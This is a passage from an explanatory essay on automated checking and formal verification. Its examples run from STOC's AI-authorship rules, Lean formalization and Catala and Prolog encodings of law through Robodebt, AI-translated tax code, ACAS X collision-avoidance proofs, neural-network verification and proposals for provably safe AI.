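STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has rewritten its rules for 2027 with this problem in mind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference is meant to help researchers learn from each other.

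STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper, and it limits each author to five submissions. Authors must post their submissions publicly, which should discourage rushed drafts and lets reviewers consult AI models without breaking confidentiality. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

They also have to send a private video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI-made slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject the paper solely because the talk is poor.

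The rules test whether somebody understands the work and will take responsibility for it. A correct paper can fail that test, and Alpöge's code probably would have. STOC asks for the central ideas in the first twelve pages and may reject a paper if reviewers would have to reconstruct them. That is reasonable for a conference, where people come to hear explanations, but it would be a poor rule for a public record of which theorems are true.

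It is too early to tell how well the rules work. The committee had guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list has 1,665, about twice the usual number. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 690 hours to watch, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. The videos are also imperfect evidence of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote, and a nervous speaker may explain badly a proof they fully understand. DeMillo and Lipton propose a test that is harder to rehearse for. They challenge AI companies to pick one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience.

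### Who will train the next experts?

Checking other people's work is also a way of learning. Friedman recalls having to defend claims against teachers who probably already believed most of them. If automated checkers take over this work, fewer people may develop the judgement to write good definitions or maintain the checkers, and people might not notice the loss until the current experts retire.

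There is little evidence that refereeing builds mathematicians' judgement. Nobody seems to have compared mathematicians who refereed a lot with those who refereed little. Carreira and colleagues describe a student who received a correct Dafny solution and didn't recognise it. The student lacked judgement, but the case doesn't show that more reviewing would have supplied it. Conference organisers are unsure what to do about newcomers. After a meeting in November, the organisers of FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, sent out a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether introducing young researchers to the field should remain a priority (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

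The worry also depends on the idea that experts learn mainly by reading finished proofs. People who maintain kernels probably learned more from building and breaking them. Experts still review new definitions in Mathlib, so newcomers there get criticism on work that checkers can't judge.

Formalizing a proof can also help mathematicians understand it. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to make sure a difficult proof of his own was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin finished formalizing it in July 2022. Partway through the work, Scholze wrote that he had not understood why his argument worked and had learned why from the formalization. The key was to turn a problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about whole numbers.

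In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check whether AI had formalized his papers correctly, even though he missed several lectures and says he was probably the worst student. His long papers have five or six parts that must all fit together at the end, and he and his collaborators can take bigger risks when Lean confirms each part along the way. This supports the hope that checkers free experts for harder work, but Taylor was already an experienced mathematician who knew what the formal statements should mean.

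Taylor also distinguishes formalizing a theorem in Lean by hand from letting an AI model write the code. Formalizing by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of the theorem, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. Using AI is a quick way to find out whether the theorem is correct. Most of the time saved in 2026 came from letting AI write the code, while Scholze's lesson came from a 19-month project that people carried out by hand. Taylor took his course in autumn 2025, a few months before AI could formalize his papers. A student who starts now can have a paper checked without ever struggling with a formal proof, and may need a teacher to insist on working through one.

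## Checking against written rules: tax law, benefits and company policy

Scholze and Taylor could rely on Lean partly because mathematics suits checkers unusually well. A checker can settle a question only if three conditions hold:

1. People can write the claim in a formal language.
2. They agree on the premises, such as the axioms of mathematics or the rules of a tax system.
3. They can establish the facts that the claim depends on.

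Mathematicians have formal languages and mostly share their axioms. A tax return, unlike a theorem about prime numbers, depends on facts about someone's life. A program can confirm that someone with a given income owes €3,412, but it can't determine from the return whether that person also did some work for cash.

Some laws come fairly close to meeting the conditions. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) gives taxes, family benefits, pensions and fines as examples of "computational law", in which terms are well defined and officials rarely need to use judgement. Governments already use software to apply these laws. In French agencies, lawyers describe the rules in ordinary language and programmers turn that description into code, often without looking at the statute. Programmers at one agency told the researchers that they spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the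 description meant.

### From a statute to a program

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for law, so that lawyers and programmers could do this work together. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly below it.

Statutes usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Take a simplified version of French family benefits, with invented amounts. A family gets €100 a month, or €50 if its income is above €70,000. But the income limit doesn't apply to a family with one child in an overseas territory. In a form close to Catala, this becomes:

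```
label general
definition benefit equals €100

label income_limit exception general
definition benefit under condition income > €70,000
consequence equals €50

exception income_limit
definition benefit under condition overseas and children = 1
consequence equals €100
```

The program uses the most specific definition that applies. A family in Lyon with two children and an income of €80,000 gets €50. An overseas family with one child and the same income gets €100, because the overseas rule overrides the income limit.

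If the programmer had made both later definitions exceptions to the general rule without ranking them, the Catala program would produce two conflicting answers for the overseas family and stop with an error. Someone would then have to ask a lawyer which rule takes precedence. In most programming languages, the order of the lines would determine the answer, with no warning that the rules conflicted.

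The overseas exemption is real, but OpenFisca, the open-source software behind the French government's benefits calculator, had left it out. Merigoux and colleagues first compared their program with the calculator on some test cases and found no disagreement. They noticed the omission only when they read OpenFisca's code, so their test cases presumably didn't include a well-off overseas family with one child.

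Programming a law also raises questions its readers may never have asked. Under one American tax rule, people who sell their home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit if they owned it, and used it as their main residence, for at least two of the previous five years. To write this in Catala, the programmers had to know how many days two years are (730, according to a regulation) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap. They don't have to, so someone could rent a house for two years, then buy it, move out, sell it two years later and still qualify. In four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, the team got through about 15 percent of this section of the tax code.

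Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, applied the method to French housing benefits, which pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients. One version of the official software was unreadable and another was secret, so they wrote 7,000 lines of code from 106 pages of laws and regulations. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours.

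They found mistakes in the regulations. One gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of figures was missing. The government corrected both in July 2022, but until then a program that followed the published text exactly would have used €459. They also found choices that programmers had made without anyone noticing. For example, the application form asks for the date a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because that made the calculation easier.

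Catala is still some way from running a national benefit. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family-benefits fund and one with the tax authority.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London had earlier tried something similar with citizenship law. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), they translated much of the 1981 act into Prolog, a language in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Their first rule was roughly that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the act came into force and a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth.

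Earlier rules repeatedly had to be rewritten to account for later sections of the act. For example, the act treated a man as the father of only his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate if the parents married later. "X is a parent of Y" therefore had to become "X is a parent of Y on date Z".

The act also presumes that a baby found abandoned in the UK qualifies for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". The program treats the baby as a citizen without evidence to the contrary, and would have to withdraw that conclusion if somebody produced a foreign birth certificate. In mathematics, by contrast, a new fact never undoes a proved theorem. Catala's exceptions work similarly to the presumption, since the family in Lyon would get €100 if the income limit that applies to them were missing from the program.

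The act does not define some of its conditions, such as "good character". Sergot and colleagues left them undefined in the program too, so its output might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and a person then has to judge whether he is.

Leith (1986) attacked the project the same year in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, accusing the team of a "muddled view of the legal process" and doubting that logic programming was much use in law. The team's claims had been fairly modest. They said that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, and that they had picked this act partly because no court decisions yet complicated it. But it is unusual for a law to be free of such decisions, and it doesn't last. Once courts have interpreted an act for a few years, a lawyer or program that relies only on its text will give bad advice.

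### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the limits of written rules with one that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which someone has to decide as they come up.

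The Imperial College approach works quite well for questions such as whether roller skates count as a vehicle. A program can treat "is a vehicle" as an open condition, like "good character", and leave the decision to an official.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same year with a more difficult case. Local patriots want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, so an official will answer "yes" to the program's question, and the program will forbid the memorial. The official may not realise this is a hard case unless they ask what the rule is for. If its purpose is to keep the paths safe and quiet, a truck on a pedestal does no harm.

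If Fuller is right, officials need the power to overrule the program when its answer defeats the purpose of the rule, even if the program leaves the vague words open. But one reason to put a rule into software is to treat similar people alike, and officials who can overrule the program can also favour some people over others.

How much this matters depends on how often such cases arise. In tax law, for example, someone who spends half the year in each of two houses may have no obvious "principal residence", and the Catala program for home sales requires a person to supply the answer. If one in 1,000 recipients of French housing benefits had a case like this, officials would have about 5,500 cases to decide, which is manageable if somebody recognises them.

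### A correct calculation under an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied its rule consistently, but the rule was unlawful. From 2015 the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had their income for the whole year, so the scheme used income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

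Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and issues a demand for A$2,600, although the student owes nothing.

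A program verifier could have proved that the Robodebt software calculated the income averages correctly. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Experts had noticed the problem, but the scheme could go ahead without their approval. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the responsible minister signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned a possible need to change the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet didn't disclose the averaging or mention any legal obstacle to it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal rejected income averaging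 in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful.

### Letting AI translate the law

Writing thousands of lines of code by hand for each benefit is slow, so researchers have tried using AI. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, trained several models on published Catala code and gave them 89 new provisions of French law. The best models wrote grammatically valid Catala 93 percent of the time, but that is weak evidence that the code matched the law. In one example the model left out an exception that began "except in the case of", and in others it invented dates. Lorenzo and colleagues don't recommend using the output as it is, but think it could save time for a lawyer and programmer working together.

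The models were small and are now old, but a second experiment from 2025 has a more lasting lesson. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared ways of calculating the tax owed in a set of American test cases. A model could answer directly, or it could translate the case into Prolog and leave the calculation to the computer. In one version the model also had to translate the tax rules, while in another it received rules that people had already translated. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, give these results, in percent:

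| Model | AI answers directly | AI translates case and rules | AI translates case, people translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong | 38 right, 1 wrong |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong | 50 right, 2 wrong |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 68 right, 7 wrong |

Where the figures add up to less than 100, the system declined to answer the remaining cases because its code had failed a check. The human translation of the rules removed most of the wrong answers but didn't produce more right ones. With GPT-5, a tax office would have had to handle 48 percent of cases itself, and only 2 percent of people would have received a wrong bill. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also found signs that models had seen the test cases in training, which inflated the scores for their direct answers. When the researchers changed the numbers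 in the rules and the cases, the systems that used Prolog held up better.

By autumn 2026 AI could translate a large set of rules by itself. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, used here as a programming language. Each box on a form became a small function. The system ran the program on sample returns and had a model rewrite any function that gave the wrong value.

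GPT-6 filled in only 38 percent of returns correctly when it worked directly from the instructions, or 66 percent with web search. The program it wrote got all 51 returns right in a separate set that accountants had prepared and the system had not seen. Writing a program probably helped more than the repair method did, since GPT-6 got 95 percent right with a program it wrote in a single pass.

This result still comes from tests. The 51 returns reached about 73 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take, and left the rest untested. Even if the returns had been a random sample from real taxpayers, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about 6 percent.

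Han and colleagues therefore also tried proofs. They picked 50 boxes at random from a version written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had Claude Code compare the function for each box with its counterpart in human-written tax software. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent for every input and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were mistakes in the AI-written version. In the seventh, the human-written software gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000, while the instructions specify $200,000.

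Han and colleagues chose forms over statutes because the tax authority writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and these instructions need far less interpretation. Experts at the authority had already decided what the statutes meant, so much of the legal work was complete before the experiment began.

### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Companies write rules too, and many now use chatbots to answer questions about them. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a formal version of the company's policy:

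1. The company uploads a document, such as its rules on parental leave. An AI model translates it into variables and logical rules, which staff can test and correct.
2. When someone asks the chatbot a question, an AI model translates the question and the answer into the same variables.
3. An automatic solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts that nobody has supplied.

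Suppose a company's leave policy reads "employees qualify if they work full time and have been with the company for at least 12 months", and a chatbot tells a full-time employee of eight months that they qualify. If the formal rule is "employees qualify if, and only if, they meet both conditions", the solver reports a contradiction. But the AI may have translated the policy word for word, as "if they meet both conditions, they qualify". That rule leaves open whether anyone else qualifies, so the solver finds no contradiction, and the person reviewing the rules has to notice that "and only if" is missing.

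When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised an accuracy of up to 99 percent, which is its own best-case figure. Independent tests of the service are hard to find, so outsiders have to rely on research into similar translations.

That research gives some reason for caution. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) had AI models explain 587 policies about who may use which computer resources, then rebuild each policy from their own explanation. The rebuilt policies often differed in meaning from the originals. When predicting how a policy would treat particular requests, even models designed for step-by-step reasoning scored only 59 to 68 percent. Amazon's service avoids the second problem because a solver applies the rules, but it still needs an AI model to translate them.

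Newer systems add more checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. A conventional program checks the code for syntax errors and contradictions, but another AI model judges whether it has the intended meaning. In *interwhen* (2026), an AI model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a Lean program and a proof that the program matches the specification. As with other AI-written specifications, the proof won't reveal whether the model misread the policy.

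### Who has to approve the rules

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko expect programmers to write the code for a law and lawyers to review it. They tested this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students read the Catala code for the American rule on home sales, in which the researchers had reversed one comparison sign. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had missed the mistake. The researchers still found this encouraging for beginners reading a foreign law.

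Trying out cases would help, as it did with other specifications. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generated hundreds of thousands of different test cases for Catala programs in less than seven hours of computing time. A lawyer couldn't work out the right answer to all of them, but could look at those in which two exceptions conflict.

The department responsible for a company policy can approve its formal version, and can rewrite the policy if the wording is ambiguous. A benefits agency has to follow the law, so it needs a lawyer to confirm that the code matches the statute and that the agency may lawfully use the method. The second check would have stopped Robodebt, because its method was unlawful. Comparing the code with its specification would not have revealed this.

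The people who approve the rules also need access to the software. The French ministries that supervise housing benefits couldn't see the fund's code and lacked the skills to inspect it. If the fund said it couldn't implement a regulation, officials rewrote the regulation, so limits in the software shaped the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it requires a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that question. For automated decisions, it recommends that agencies let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed. In a review, the student with the A$2,600 debt could produce payslips showing which fortnights they had worked.

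## Proofs about physical systems and about AI behaviour

To prove that two aircraft won't collide, engineers have to make assumptions about how quickly the aircraft will climb and how the pilots will react. They write these assumptions into a formal model and prove a theorem about the model. As Fetzer argued about computers, only observation can support the further claim that the real system behaves as the model describes. Models of computers are usually very good, but models of pilots, viruses or voters are far less accurate.

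### Proving that two aircraft won't collide

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for large passenger aircraft. It gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb" when another aircraft comes too close. It picks the instruction from a huge table of scores, which a computer calculated from the estimated chances that each aircraft would climb, descend or turn.

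Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when this advice is safe. They count it as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their formal model makes these assumptions:

- The system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.
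- The aircraft with ACAS X may climb or descend, but it doesn't turn.
- Its pilot starts to obey most instructions within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and keeps obeying until a new one arrives.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, when one pilot receives the instruction to climb. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second per second, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach the required climb rate of 25 feet per second. From then on, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet t seconds after the instruction. It must be more than 100 feet above the other aircraft before they are within 500 feet horizontally, and it gains that height in about 5.6 seconds. The instruction is therefore safe if the aircraft start at least 500 + 800 × 5.6 feet apart, or about 5,000 feet. If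 the pilot takes five seconds to react and flies level in the meantime, the distance grows to about 9,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this kind, which describe a "safe region" for each instruction. They then used KeYmaera, a proof assistant for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the aircraft will never collide if they start in the safe region and every new instruction also satisfies the formula.

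The theorem is only about the formula, so to connect it to the table, the team checked the instruction at 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming a three-second reaction time, about 15 billion points, or 2.3 percent, had an unsafe instruction where a safe one existed. The other 97.7 percent include points where no instruction could have guaranteed safety, so that figure is not a safety rating.

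In one counterexample, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 feet per second. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is shrinking by 180 feet per second. If neither pilot did anything, the climbing aircraft would be about 1,000 feet above the other when they met horizontally 22 seconds later. But the table's instruction is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after climbing another 155 feet, while the other aircraft keeps descending. After 22 seconds, they are 67 feet apart vertically and less than a foot apart horizontally.

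Jeannin and colleagues traced this mostly to a poor estimate of timing in the table, which the developers began improving. Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because the model required each instruction to be safe forever, while ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. The team also checked only the points stored in the table, while the real system calculates values between them and adjusts the result for things like nearby ground.

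A model with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful for finding mistakes. Aircraft usually fly straight, so a system that causes two aircraft flying straight to collide needs fixing, whatever else the model omits. But to guarantee safety, the model has to cover everything that might happen.

Later work removed some of the assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for instructions that the system corrects later, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) let the two pilots make independent decisions. The proofs also took a lot of human effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts one of them at hundreds of hours, and automates the part that works out the safe region.

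Some dangers fall outside all these models. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and the older collision-avoidance system gave conflicting advice. A theorem that assumes pilots obey the system doesn't apply when a pilot follows the controller instead.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. One version of ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X that advises aircraft to turn, consists of 45 small networks with about 13,000 parameters each. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, counts about 50 safety properties that researchers have verified for this version. One is that a network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much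 slower. Each property concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, and the paper lists their cumulative effect among the unsolved difficulties.

The most common property that researchers verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. If f(x) is the label that a network f gives to a picture x, then f is locally robust at x when

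f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single number in the picture, and ε is the largest change allowed. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test.

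Verifiers work with ranges of values. Suppose a unit in the network calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such ranges through to the network's final scores. If the score for "cat" is at least 2.1 and the score for "dog" is at most 1.7, no allowed change to the input can make the network score "dog" above "cat".

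The ranges are often too wide to settle the question. If two units both pass on the value of a, the difference between their outputs is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers keep track of how the values are related. They also split the set of allowed pictures into smaller parts and prove the result for each part separately, which can take a very long time.

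*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which researchers compare these tools. The largest has 138 million parameters, though some of its tests change only one pixel. The vision transformers, which resemble the networks behind chatbots more closely, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The designers kept the vision transformers small because transformers are hard to verify, and these networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly.

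Claude Code took about two months to write the tool that came second in the competition. Nobody has to trust the tool when it finds a counterexample, because the organisers can check it by running the network on the altered picture. They have no such check when a tool reports that a property holds, so they accept the report unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

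Proving that a network's answer is robust shows that it is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust because its answer never changes.

A formula for "harmless" would need a precise set of inputs and a precise test for the outputs. One of the competition's benchmarks, about chatbots that must admit to being machines when asked, shows how hard it is to specify even the inputs. Its designers collected questions, generated rephrasings of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then has to prove that a small network recognises every point in a box around those lists. But the box might leave out another way of asking the question, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

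Specifying which AI outputs are harmful is even harder. A genuine photograph of a flooded street is harmless in a news report about that flood, but misleading if someone posts it as evidence of a different flood. The picture is the same in both cases, so a formula that refers only to the picture can't distinguish them. The formula would also have to describe who sees the picture and what they believe.

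### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a formal world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. A verifier would then produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none will occur.

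ACAS X fits this pattern quite well. The equations of motion and the assumptions about pilots are the world model, and the specification is that the aircraft never come too close. Dalrymple and colleagues want an uncertain world model to overestimate the range of what might happen where possible, and Jeannin and colleagues' model does this. It lets the aircraft accelerate up or down at a third of gravity while the pilot is reacting, even though most pilots would not do so.

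In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark suggests that, because large networks are hard to verify, researchers could extract what a network has learned as a program and verify that instead. In his example, which he calls a toy, an automated tool extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers. This approach helps only if a network's skill can be written as a short program, and nobody knows whether skills such as giving advice can be.

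### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism of these proposals is by Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Take the proposal for a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make anything harmful. Dickson raises three main difficulties:

1. **The model.** To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, someone would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
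2. **The initial data.** A simulation has to start from measurements of a real body. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
3. **The specification.** Someone has to define harm. For misinformation this may be impossible, since true statements can mislead.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Buyers would have to physically inspect the machine repeatedly, not just check the proof.

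Steve Omohundro wrote a long reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in which Dickson criticizes a proposal by Omohundro and Tegmark, among others. Omohundro agrees with most of the specific points but argues that engineers can design new systems that are easy to prove things about, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He adds that the laws of physics behind everyday life are completely known, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested formal models.

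Another reader doubted that known laws help much in practice. Nobody could have used the basic theory of particles alone to predict how water freezes under high pressure. Physicists choose their approximations by looking at how water behaves, and choose different ones for glass fibres or for friction. Knowing the laws therefore doesn't replace people who have studied the particular material.

Omohundro's first argument is stronger, but it changes what is being proved. He explained in the discussion that he wanted to protect infrastructure from attack, for example by proving that a program never reveals a secret key. One reader thought such proofs were realistic, unlike a proof that a program never harms anything elsewhere. Ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and no specification can list every such bug.

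The claim about the DNA machine can be narrowed in the same way. "This machine never makes a sequence on this list" is a precise statement, and a verifier could check the machine's software against it. But biologists would have to draw up the list, and any dangerous sequence they missed would pass. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks that proving DNA harmless in general would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but broadly favours verified software.

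Dickson's criticism has held up fairly well. Omohundro expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026 and thought this would lead to rapid progress, and AI has since gone well beyond that level. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. Dickson's objections were about models, data and specifications, which easier proofs don't supply. The ACAS X work shows, however, that Dickson confined proofs too narrowly to software. A theorem about moving aircraft was possible because a few numbers describe the situation and the laws of motion are simple.

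### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. Dalrymple led it at first. One part, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Another was to develop the AI that would use these tools. In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for £18 million to lead the AI development, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

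ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the abilities it had planned to pay for. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries, less than a year later, suggest that this was a good guess.

The programme put more effort into the language and tools instead, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA's examples include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

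ARIA said it cancelled the competition because of the speed of AI progress, and it hasn't conceded Dickson's objections. But its first applications are chips and programming languages, which engineers already have good formal models of because people designed them. Models of bodies or societies would be a much harder test of the original idea.

### Who can vouch for a model

The ACAS X model assumes that a pilot reacts within five seconds. A logician can confirm that the theorem follows from this assumption but cannot tell from the proof whether pilots react that fast. Pilots might know, and so might researchers who have timed them in simulators. Aerospace engineers can judge the assumed accelerations, and specialists in radar and navigation can estimate how wrong the measured positions might be. For the DNA machine, the experts would be virologists and the engineers who inspect the hardware.

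Comparing a model's predictions with what happens is a good start, but accurate predictions don't make a model safe to rely on, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. A model might predict aircraft movements correctly on 9,999 flights out of 10,000 and fail on the one where two pilots are both trying to avoid colliding. Somebody has to know which rare situations matter and test the model on them.

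Software can do part of this job during a flight. Jeannin and colleagues talked with the FAA's developers about adding a final check that would replace any instruction outside the safe region. A similar monitor could check the assumptions and alert the pilot when one failed, for example because the other aircraft had started to turn. The pilot would then know that the guarantee no longer held, though possibly too late to act.

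### Waiting for results

Most work in medicine, science and policy has no formal model that anyone would trust as the basis for a proof. Tegmark argues that selling very advanced AI without a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, as it is for medicines, but the bounds on medicines come from trials on patients, not from proofs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the 3/n rule puts the rate of that side effect below one in 1,000. Measurement can act as a checker in such cases because it can show that an expert is wrong, whatever the expert's reasoning.

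Real-world use can reveal software errors that a developer's own tests miss. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Finding this out required real patients and doctors who could identify which of them had sepsis.

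Measurement is often slow. Imagine a city with 20 road deaths a year whose advisers expect a lower speed limit to prevent four of them. Deaths typically vary by about four or five from year to year by chance, so a single year with fewer deaths wouldn't show that the new limit had worked. To be reasonably confident that a fall from 20 to 16 wasn't due to chance, the city would need about nine years of figures before the change and nine after it. Cars would become safer during that time, so the city would also have to compare its figures with those of cities that had kept the old limit.

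Advisers themselves can be checked by scoring their forecasts. A common method is to square each forecast's error, so a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Suppose each event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one adviser always says 70 percent while another always says 60 percent. Their scores would differ by only 0.01 on average, and it would take about 340 independent forecasts from each to tell reliably which adviser is better, or 34 years at ten forecasts a year.

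Neither method covers all of an expert's advice. If the city lowers the speed limit, nobody will see what would have happened on the same streets otherwise. And no measurement can determine how many minutes of extra travel time a saved life is worth.

### Is AI pulling apart on the two kinds of work?

If AI improves mainly on tasks that automated checkers can verify, experts will remain most necessary for other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They think the gap matters for predictions that AI will soon automate AI research, since most tests of that ability use verifiable tasks.

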